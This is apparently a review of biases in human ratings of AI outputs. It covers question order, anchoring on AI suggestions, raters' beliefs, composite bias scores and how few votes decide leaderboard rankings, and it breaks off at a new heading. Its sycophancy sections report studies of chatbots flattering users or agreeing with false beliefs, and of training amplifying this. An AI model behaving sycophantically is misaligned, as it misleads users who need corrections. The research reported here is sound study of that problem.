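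Raters often answer several questions about one item, and an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate-speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they labelled offensive hardly changed (33.8% when the offensive-language question came first and 35.4% when it came second).

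Kern and colleagues then tested five layouts on 3,000 tweets, randomly assigning 917 American raters to the layouts. Three raters labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| For each tweet, hate speech then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive language then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
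| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Hate-speech labels were again more common when that question came first, but the difference was much smaller than in 2022. When the questions alternated, it was 1.4 points. This is only about twice the standard error even if all the labels are independent, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets, so it could easily be chance. (The paper reports a t-statistic of 5.93, which is hard to square with its own percentages.)

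The layout with both questions on one screen stands out more clearly because it produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also required the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, although the instructions allowed them to tick both. When raters went through all their tweets twice, they assigned each label less often if they looked for it on the second pass, possibly because of fatigue.

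These differences carried over to AI models. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, separately on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label. For offensive language, it was 77.2% when the training labels came from the single screen and between 79.2% and 80.2% when they came from the other layouts. This doesn't prove that the single-screen labels were wrong, because the test labels came mostly from the other layouts and nobody knows the true share of offensive tweets.

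### AI suggestions as anchors

To save time, many projects show raters an AI's proposed label and ask them to correct it. The proposal anchors their judgments, and because every rater sees the same proposal, its errors don't average out.

Researchers can measure how strongly a suggested score pulls ratings toward it by showing different suggestions to random halves of the raters. If a suggestion of 40 leads to an average rating of 55, and a suggestion of 80 leads to an average of 65, a 40-point change in the suggestion has moved the average by 10 points, a pull of 25%. A suggestion that is 20 points too high would then raise the average by about 5 points.

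Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) ran an experiment with 410 raters and more than 7,000 ratings. In the main part, raters read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and decided which of 20 themes each contained, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some raters had no help. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags, as a list labeled as AI-generated, or as options already highlighted on the form.

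When raters did not see the themes GPT-4 had suggested, their majority verdicts included 40% of them. When raters saw the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented, so telling raters that the themes came from AI did little to weaken the effect. Highlighting the suggestions on the form increased unanimity the most. All five raters accepted 38% of the suggested themes in that group, compared with 8% in the group that did not see them.

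The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. The unassisted raters found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Raters who saw GPT-4's tags as a list found 19, which moved reliance on data from the rarest of three personal motivations to a tie for second.

The researchers graded the same GPT-4 labels against unassisted raters' labels and against labels from raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 with the unassisted labels to 0.79 with the assisted ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters had seen Llama's suggestions.

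Some of this change could be an improvement, since twenty themes are a lot to remember and a suggestion may remind a rater of one they overlooked. The experiment had no expert labels, so it can't show how often raters were right to accept a suggestion. But it does show that a developer can't use assisted labels as an independent test of the model that made the suggestions.

Raters took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. Assisted raters felt more confident, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unassisted raters.

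### Who corrects the AI, and when

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task with objectively right answers. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from ten tables in company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied whether anyone who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75.

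People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures than people who only had to click "incorrect". They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was similar, at 68% compared with 66%. A regression that adjusted for other factors found no clear difference in accuracy. The extra work made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which would do more harm on a task where the AI made more errors.

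Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures had a clear effect. The result for the first three figures is evidence against the idea that people's opinion of an AI stays fixed after a good or bad start, at least over ten items.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

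The sceptics' advantage in accuracy may depend on how unreliable the AI was. Beck and colleagues calculated accuracy from the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have scored 57% and accepting every figure 43%. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 35% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly rejects 30%. With four errors in seven, the sceptic is more accurate, by 71% to 67%. If only one figure in ten is wrong, the enthusiast is more accurate, by 69.5% to 66%.

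Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Human review may therefore remove an AI's obvious slips and leave its conceptual mistakes in the data. The experiment had no comparison group working without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to anchoring and how many to the difficulty of the task.

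Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether the apparent source of a suggested grade affects the grade teachers give. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The student had four correct answers and deserved 8 in half the cases, and had one correct answer and deserved 2 in the other half. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked for their own grades.

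Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from AI. Their own grades averaged 1.58 points from the fair one, compared with 1.38 when the grade came from a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.50. They describe this as a 22% larger gap, though the unadjusted averages differ by 14%.

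For the lenient grade, the source made no clear difference. The estimated effect was −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades is still possible. In a test that combined both cases, however, the AI label had a different effect on harsh grades than on lenient ones.

The reason is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases. The teachers gave these ratings after grading the exercise, so they may partly have been justifying their grades. As in Beck's experiment, every participant saw a suggested grade, so the results measure the effect of the AI label, not the full effect of seeing a suggestion.

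Other experiments have found that people rely on AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found this in an online fact-checking task and attributed it mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

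These findings are compatible with anchoring because they measure how far a rater's final score is from the best estimate, while anchoring is measured from the score the rater would have given alone. Suppose a rater would score an answer 40 alone, the AI suggests 80, and the best estimate from both sources is 70. A rater who settles on 55 has moved 15 points towards the AI's score but is still 15 points short of the best estimate. A developer who wants the most accurate label may wish the rater had moved further, but one who wants to know what people think of the answer without AI needs the original 40, and can get it only from raters who haven't seen the suggestion.

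## Raters who favour answers that match their beliefs

Raters also bring their own opinions to the task, which can lead to confirmation bias. Someone who thinks nuclear power is dangerous may mark an answer down for defending it, even if the argument is careful.

This bias is hard to detect because people also agree with answers that are right. If a doctor gives 90 to an answer that recommends the standard treatment and 30 to one that advises against it, the doctor's beliefs and the quality of the answers could both explain the scores. To separate these explanations, researchers need raters who disagree with each other, since an answer's quality is the same whoever reads it.

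### The belief-by-stance test

Researchers first measure what raters believe about an issue. They then show the raters two answers that take opposite sides but have the same length, tone and quality of evidence. If the gap between the two answers' ratings depends on what the rater believes, belief and stance interact.

Suppose supporters and opponents of rent control score two such answers from 0 to 100:

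| Raters | Answer in favour | Answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 72 | 60 |
| Opponents | 62 | 66 |

Supporters score the answer in favour 12 points higher than the other answer, and opponents score it 4 points lower. The interaction is 12 − (−4) = 16 points. Answers that the rater agrees with average 69 and the others average 61, so agreement adds 8 points, half the interaction. With 100 independent ratings in each cell and a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval for this advantage runs from about 4 to 12 points.

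The table also shows two differences that are not confirmation bias. The answer in favour scores 4 points higher on average across the two groups, perhaps because it is better written despite the matching. Supporters give ratings that average 2 points higher than opponents' ratings, so they may be more generous.

How much the bias distorts the overall result depends on the mix of beliefs among the raters. An evenly divided pool gives the answer in favour of rent control a lead of 4 points, while a pool with four supporters for every opponent gives it a lead of 8.8. If every rater supported rent control, the table would have only one row and the test would be impossible. This is a problem when studying popular misconceptions, because researchers may struggle to find raters who don't hold them.

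The same test works for pairwise comparisons. In the pairwise model described earlier, x becomes the rater's belief and z the answer's stance.

An interaction between raters' beliefs and the side an answer takes shows that beliefs affect ratings, but not that the raters are being unreasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief also has grounds to doubt an answer that contradicts it. Researchers can test for bias more directly by planting the same error, such as a miscalculated percentage, in answers on opposing sides. If raters miss the error more often when they agree with the answer, superior knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference.

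### When to ask about beliefs

If researchers ask raters for their opinions after the rating task, a persuasive answer may already have changed some raters' minds. Those raters will seem to have favoured the answer because it matched their existing beliefs, even though they adopted those beliefs after reading it.

Asking raters about their beliefs immediately before the task reminds them of their position and hints at the purpose of the study. Some may then rate in line with the opinion they have just stated, while others may lean the other way to appear fair, so the measured bias could be larger or smaller than in ordinary work. It is safer to ask days or weeks earlier, among questions on unrelated subjects. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, for example, used a survey of attitudes to AI from a week before.

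Long questionnaires also drive people away. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) asked American crowdworkers about their politics, trust in government and belief in science, and tested their reasoning, just before they judged political statements. Of the 2,742 people who started, 75% gave up, almost all by the time they reached the first statement, and only about 302 finished. The researchers reported 18% more abandonment than in an earlier study with two fewer questionnaires. People who stay through so many questions may rate differently from those who leave.

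### Political beliefs and fact-checking

Draws and colleagues used these data to test preregistered hypotheses about confirmation bias. The workers judged 180 statements that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The researchers converted both sets of verdicts to a scale of −1 (false), 0 and 1 (true), then checked whether a worker's error depended on the combination of the worker's party and the party behind the statement.

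Workers overestimated truthfulness by 0.33 points on average, but there was no clear interaction between the two parties (F = 1.59, p = 0.112). The test could easily have missed an interaction because party was only a rough measure of belief. For example, 53% of the workers supported a wall on the southern US border, but only 27% called themselves Republicans. A third of the statements concerned Australian politics, where an American's party affiliation is a weak predictor of which side they would favour.

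The statistical test also appears to have covered any pattern among four groups of workers and four parties, since its p-value matches a test with nine degrees of freedom. A test of only the predicted pattern, in which Democrats and Republicans each favour their own side's statements, would have been more sensitive. Draws and colleagues had seen a slight trend of that kind in an earlier dataset. They also mention a 2020 study by La Barbera and colleagues in which political background was the main bias affecting how well workers spotted misinformation.

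Workers judged statements as truer when they liked the speaker (r = 0.25). Liking the speaker may have influenced their truth ratings, but they rated both in the same task, so a believable statement could also have made them like the speaker more.

### The rater's belief and the user's belief

When people rate chatbots, the prompt may also contain a belief. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks why. A chatbot that answers as if this were true is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user when it should correct them. A rater who prefers this answer may share the misconception, which would be confirmation bias, or may know the claim is false but find the correction rude.

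Researchers can separate the effect of raters' own beliefs from that of the user's opinion by measuring the raters' beliefs and showing them the question with and without the user's opinion. Suppose that without it, raters who share the user's misconception choose the false answer 60% of the time and other raters choose it 20%. If adding the user's opinion raises these figures to 65% and 25%, the rater's own belief accounts for 40 points and the user's opinion for 5.

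Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish sycophancy from the effect they expect from strain, which could make raters favour comforting answers even when the user has expressed no belief.

On Arena, the user and the rater are the same person, so the rater holds the beliefs expressed in the prompt unless the user is playing a part. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but have not tested, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings by independent people. Independent raters would not solve the whole problem, because they may share a common misconception and are less able to tell what the user meant.

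Most preference datasets contain the user's prompt but don't record the rater's beliefs. Studies of these datasets can therefore measure whether raters favour answers that agree with the user, but not whether they favour answers that match their own beliefs.

### How much preference data reward agreement

The best-known early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A regression then estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice with the others held constant.

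Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Each feature had a small effect, changing an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The adjustment for truthfulness relied on GPT-4's judgements, so some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for accuracy that GPT-4 failed to recognise.

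Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers read a user's statement of the misconception and chose between an answer that explained the truth and one that persuasively agreed with the user. To make the false answers as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Raters usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were judging replies to someone else's belief and could not look anything up, so they may have been fooled by a good argument rather than attracted to agreement.

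A Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), dealt more directly with the problem that agreeing with the user is often correct. An automated grader classified the claims in users' prompts with labels such as valid, invalid and contested, then scored how strongly each answer agreed with those claims, from 0 to 6. The grader matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

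They applied the grader to samples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described earlier. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table shows this gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
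|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Excluding the many pairs tied on agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found a small but significant preference for sycophantic answers in four datasets.

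Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreeing is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF, where the gap was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the gap for invalid moral claims there was the largest in the table, at 23.4 points. Some categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points, but the 23.4-point gap would still be clearly above zero.

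Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues would predict this result. But raters for HH-RLHF also acted as the user, and they hardly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. The two answers on Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable model might also have been better in other ways.

Gaps also varied with how much was at stake for the user. The gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A developer therefore can't assume that raters become more willing to see a user corrected when a mistake would have serious consequences.

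### Whether raters are to blame for sycophancy

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI judgments of the same answers. They generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to be more sycophantic, then rewrote that version to be neutral. Because both answers in a pair were rewrites, they were more alike in other respects. Three Prolific participants in the US or UK judged each pair, and the majority decided.

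People chose the sycophantic answer about 50% of the time. Three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Four reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. Choosing at random would produce 50% disagreement, so the reward models roughly matched how often people chose sycophantic answers but predicted their choices on individual pairs not much better than chance.

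These results suggest that human raters are not necessarily to blame when a chatbot flatters its users. If a company uses a language model to grade answers, the model's grades may favour sycophantic answers much more than people's do. However, human raters might be less careful in ordinary work, since these participants had to justify each choice in writing and judged at most three pairs per study.

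The 50% figure also does not rule out confirmation bias, because Bharadwaj and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed. Suppose half of them think modern art is lazy and choose the answer that agrees with this view 80% of the time, while the other half choose it 20% of the time. The average would be 50%, even though participants' beliefs strongly affected their choices.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how an AI judge could make a model more sycophantic. From 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen to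 produce it, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions.

Sycophancy can also appear without any further training. Across 14 models, inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. If a chatbot becomes more sycophantic after a company adds a memory feature, the company should check that feature before replacing its raters.

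### How training can amplify a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a preference for agreement in the ratings makes the trained model more sycophantic. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, to which the model may respond by agreeing or by correcting the user. As in the earlier example of comforting answers, idealised training weights each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training (1/λ in that example). It follows that

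new odds of agreeing = old odds × M₁/M₀

where M₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers the model might give, and M₀ is the same average over the correcting answers. Agreement increases if M₁ is larger than M₀. When β is small, this happens if agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and the increase is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the difference in average reward, where p is the original probability of agreeing.

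Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, and all answers of the same kind have the same reward. If the model originally agrees 30% of the time, training raises this to 34% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 10. The rate rises by fewer percentage points if the model rarely agrees before training. Starting from 1%, it reaches 1.2% with β = 1 and about 7% with β = 10.

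To trace the reward difference back to the ratings, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each comparison with a correcting one. Only these comparisons can show a preference for one kind of answer over the other. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the average log-odds equals the difference in average reward. A positive average then means that weak training will increase sycophancy.

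Raters with this bias favour answers that agree with the user, whichever side of a debate the user is on. They might reward agreement with a left-wing user on one prompt and with a right-wing user on the next, so balancing the political views in the prompts would not remove the bias.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09, so their average reward is slightly lower, and very weak training would reduce sycophancy.

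Stronger training would reverse this result. Once β exceeds about 0.1, the plausible answers gain more than the absurd ones lose, because training has made the absurd ones rare. With β = 1, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 37% of the time afterwards. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which weak training increases agreement but strong training reduces it because a few corrections have extremely high rewards. A developer who knows only the average rewards can't be sure what a full training run will do.

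The theory also assumes unlimited rating data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues relax one assumption by allowing preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the reward model's predicted win rates are off by 1 percentage point on average, and all true and predicted rates lie between 10% and 90%. Agreeing answers are then certain to have the higher average reward if their average log-odds of winning exceed 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

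To see how often this happens in practice, they used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Sharma and colleagues had also seen effects in both directions. Selecting answers with the preference model used to train Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023, made an earlier model less likely to accept users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But Claude 2 itself repeated users'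 mistakes and gave biased feedback on arguments more often over the course of its reinforcement learning.

The 30–40% figure does not measure bias among raters. Shapira and colleagues told the model to support the user for one set of answers and to be accurate for the other, so the two sets may differ in warmth or length, which the study did not control for. Some prompts, such as one that asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, did not contain a false belief. A reward model may also prefer a false answer because it does not know the true one. Scoring the same answers against a version of the question without the user's suggestion would show how much of the preference depends on agreeing with the user.

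## Combining several bias measurements

A team that has measured six biases in its ratings still has to decide whether to use the ratings. One overall score would simplify that decision and let the team compare vendors or track one rater pool from month to month. Economists have built scores like this for countries for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) says that such scores make complex matters easier to interpret but may "disguise serious failings" in one area.

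### What a single score requires

The components need a common unit before they can be combined. Thomas and colleagues summarise the biases of Bing's raters in points for the hour of the day, points per hour for time in a session, and a percentage for the left side of the screen. Adding these numbers would be meaningless. Standardising each bias against its average and spread across rater pools removes the units, but it makes the score relative. A pool could then look better only because the others got worse, and a bias that was equally bad in every pool would score zero.

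The combined score also has to account for the direction of each bias. If night work lowers a model's rating by 3 points and the raters' age mix raises it by 3, the two cancel in the final rating. Averaging the sizes of these biases gives 3, while averaging their signed values gives 0. The signed average is right for the current rating but will be wrong once the team fixes either bias.

Then the team needs weights, which the OECD calls "essentially value judgements". Equal weights are a judgement too. If a team runs three tests on timing and one on age, equal weights give timing three-quarters of the total.

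Finally, the team needs a threshold for how much bias is acceptable, and that threshold has to depend on the decision the ratings will inform. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) mentions a common convention that treats effects within about 0.18 of zero on the log-odds scale as negligible. An effect of 0.18 raises a system's win rate in an otherwise even pairwise comparison from 50% to 54.5%. That may be harmless in a satisfaction survey but could change the order of the top systems on a leaderboard.

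### Mean, maximum, distance or profile

Suppose a team has measured four biases in two rater pools, all in points on a 100-point scale:

| Source of bias | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Age mix | 3 | 0 |
| Country mix | 3 | 0 |
| Time of day | 3 | 0 |
| Raters' beliefs | 3 | 12 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum | 3 | 12 |

With a threshold of 5 points, both pools pass on the mean, although pool B has a severe problem with raters' beliefs. A weighted mean has the same weakness unless the severe bias has a large weight. The OECD suggests a geometric mean for scores in which strong areas should not fully make up for weak ones, but that works only when high numbers are good. A geometric mean of biases would hide the problem even more, because the three zeros would give pool B a perfect score of 0.

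The maximum catches pool B's problem but can miss several smaller biases that add up. If all four of pool A's biases favour the same model, they could total 12 points, as much as pool B's single bias.

The Mahalanobis distance allows for components that tend to move together. For two biases x and y, measured in standard deviations and with correlation ρ, it is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²)

If x and y are both 2 and uncorrelated, D is 2.8. If their correlation is 0.8, D is only 2.1, because the second bias adds little information. But if x is 2 and y is −2 with the same correlation, D is 6.3, because biases that usually move together have moved in opposite directions. D measures how unusual a batch of ratings is, not how much harm it does. It is therefore reasonable for flagging batches in routine monitoring but a poor basis for accepting or rejecting ratings, since two opposite biases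 might cancel in the result.

A profile lists each bias with its uncertainty and doesn't combine them into a total. A team can't use it to rank ten vendors, but can use it to see what to fix. For example, the profile shows that Pool B needs raters with different beliefs, which a total wouldn't reveal however it was calculated.

### Counting one bias twice

Suppose most of a company's night-time raters live in Country X. These are the average scores for comparable answers:

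| Shift | Raters in Country X | Raters elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 60 (980 ratings) | 64 (20 ratings) |
| Day | 60 (20 ratings) | 64 (980 ratings) |

Testing country alone gives a 4-point gap. Testing shift alone gives a 3.8-point gap (night-time ratings average 60.1 and daytime ratings 63.9). The two gaps add up to almost 8 points, but no two cells of the table differ by more than 4. In a joint model with terms for both, the country effect is 4 points and the shift effect is zero.

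The joint model estimates the combined effect of shift and country much more precisely than their separate effects. If ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the combined effect is about 2 to 6 points. The interval for shift alone is −6 to 6, because only 40 of the 2,000 ratings help separate the effect of shift from that of country. The company can use the combined effect to judge how far off the current ratings are. To choose a remedy, it needs to know the cause, so it would have to recruit some daytime raters in Country X.

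Two highly correlated measures don't always count the same thing twice. For example, the OECD found a correlation of 0.88 between the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, but the two may measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Similarly, fatigue and distress might rise together among raters but need different solutions.

### When the joint model gets too big

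Joint models grow quickly as factors are added. For the Bing ratings, a model with a term for every combination of weekday, hour and location (20 combinations of language and region) would have 7 × 24 × 20 = 3,360 cells. With about 295,000 ratings, each cell would have only about 88. Given a standard deviation of 25 points, each cell's average would have a standard error of 2.7 points, which is larger than most of the time effects Thomas and colleagues were trying to measure.

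Partial pooling makes such a model usable by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose the true effects of these cells vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a cell appears to be 6 points low, the model would estimate that it is only 0.7 points low, because a gap that large is probably mostly chance. With ten times as many ratings, the estimate would be 3.5 points low.

Maurer and colleagues used a more selective version, the horseshoe prior, which pushes small, uncertain effects almost to zero but barely changes large, clear ones. This let them consider up to 5,264 effects in one model of harmful-language ratings. Even so, they reached the limits of their software and had to analyse three subsets of their largest dataset that made up about 16% of it.

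A team can also leave out the combinations, as HUMAINE does, but it may miss a bias that exists only in one of them. For automated graders, Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute start with a term for each grader's strictness, then add terms only for specific biases they suspect, such as a grader favouring its own model's answers or longer ones. They use simulated data to demonstrate how to find these biases, so their examples don't show how large the biases are in practice.

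### Measuring the change in the final result

The most useful common unit for bias measurements is how much the biases change the result that people will act on. A team fits a joint model and uses it to predict the result twice, once for the raters and conditions it had and once for the target population under the intended conditions. The difference between the two predictions is the combined bias. In this difference, opposing biases offset each other and overlapping biases count only once. Each bias is also weighted by how many comparisons it affects and how differently it affects the AI systems being compared.

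In pairwise comparisons, a bias of 0.2 in Bradley–Terry strength towards one answer raises that answer's win rate in an even contest from 50% to 55%. Multiplying strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points, the units of Arena's chess-style scale. A bias of 0.2 therefore equals about 35 points, slightly more than the 34 points that separated first place from fifteenth in Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026. The effect on the win rate is smaller in lopsided contests. A model that would win 90% of the time without the bias wins 91.7% with it.

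A model gets the full 35 points only if the bias helps it in every comparison. If the bias affects a tenth of the votes in an otherwise even contest, the model's win rate is 50.5% and its advantage is about 3.5 points.

Suppose model A leads model B by 12 points, and raters have a preference for bullet points, worth 0.2, that the target population doesn't share. A uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and B in 20%. The preference gives A an average advantage of roughly 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 17 points, so without it A would trail by 5. If both models used bullet points equally often, the preference wouldn't change their ranking.

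Safety ratings usually produce a label, so the team can count how many labels flip. Rastogi and colleagues did this in the simulations described earlier. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men would probably have passed. In the bias category, White raters passed 17 images that other raters would probably have flagged.

Two cases suggest that this unit works better than the average size of a bias. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports a rise in "both are bad" votes that would dominate most composite scores, although voters' preferences between the two answers showed no trend in 2024. The rise matters to a developer who trains on labels of acceptable answers, but hardly at all to one who only wants to know which model people prefer.

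Age shows the opposite pattern in the image ratings. Overall harm scores hardly differed between generations, so a composite based on average gaps would give age almost no weight. But Generation Z raters flagged more images in the bias category than older raters did.

A weakness of this unit is that a team has to recalculate it for every decision, because raters who are good enough for choosing between two very different models can be useless for choosing between two similar ones. It also covers only the biases in the joint model.

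### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Checking whether the ranking changes is a very sensitive test when the top models are nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change which model came first. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the change.

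| Data | Comparisons | Removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by a version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence, because a vote moves the strengths in proportion to how unexpected it is. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its strength down 19 times as hard as a win would push it up. (The paper contradicts itself on which version of GPT-4 was leading, but removing losses can only have helped the version that suffered them, so that version must have been second.)

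Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also has only six models, which may be further apart in quality. No rater's taste decides who wins a basketball game, yet removing 17 of almost 110,000 games still changes the top team. A fragile first place therefore suggests that the race is close and doesn't necessarily mean that the raters are bad.

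*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the exercise and also tested reversing votes. Changing first place on Chatbot Arena took three reversed votes or five removed votes, while Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two. On WebDev Arena it took 179 removals, compared with 18 for Huang and colleagues. Neither method is sure to find the smallest possible set, so all these figures are upper limits on the number of votes needed.

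Oyarhoseini and colleagues then set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by more than the margin of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. Changing 30 votes at random hardly affected the overall order.

Real biases fall between these extremes, since they shift votes in a consistent direction but don't specifically affect the most influential ones. Random votes can also change rankings if there are enough of them. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) simulated indifferent voters, and according to Huang and colleagues, making 10% of votes random moved two models by up to five ranks.

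A team should report a bias in Elo points, alongside the gap between the models and that gap's margin of error. If a bias of 2 points changes the leader, the two models were effectively tied, but if it takes a bias of 35 points, the team has a reason to distrust the ranking.

### False alarms from many tests

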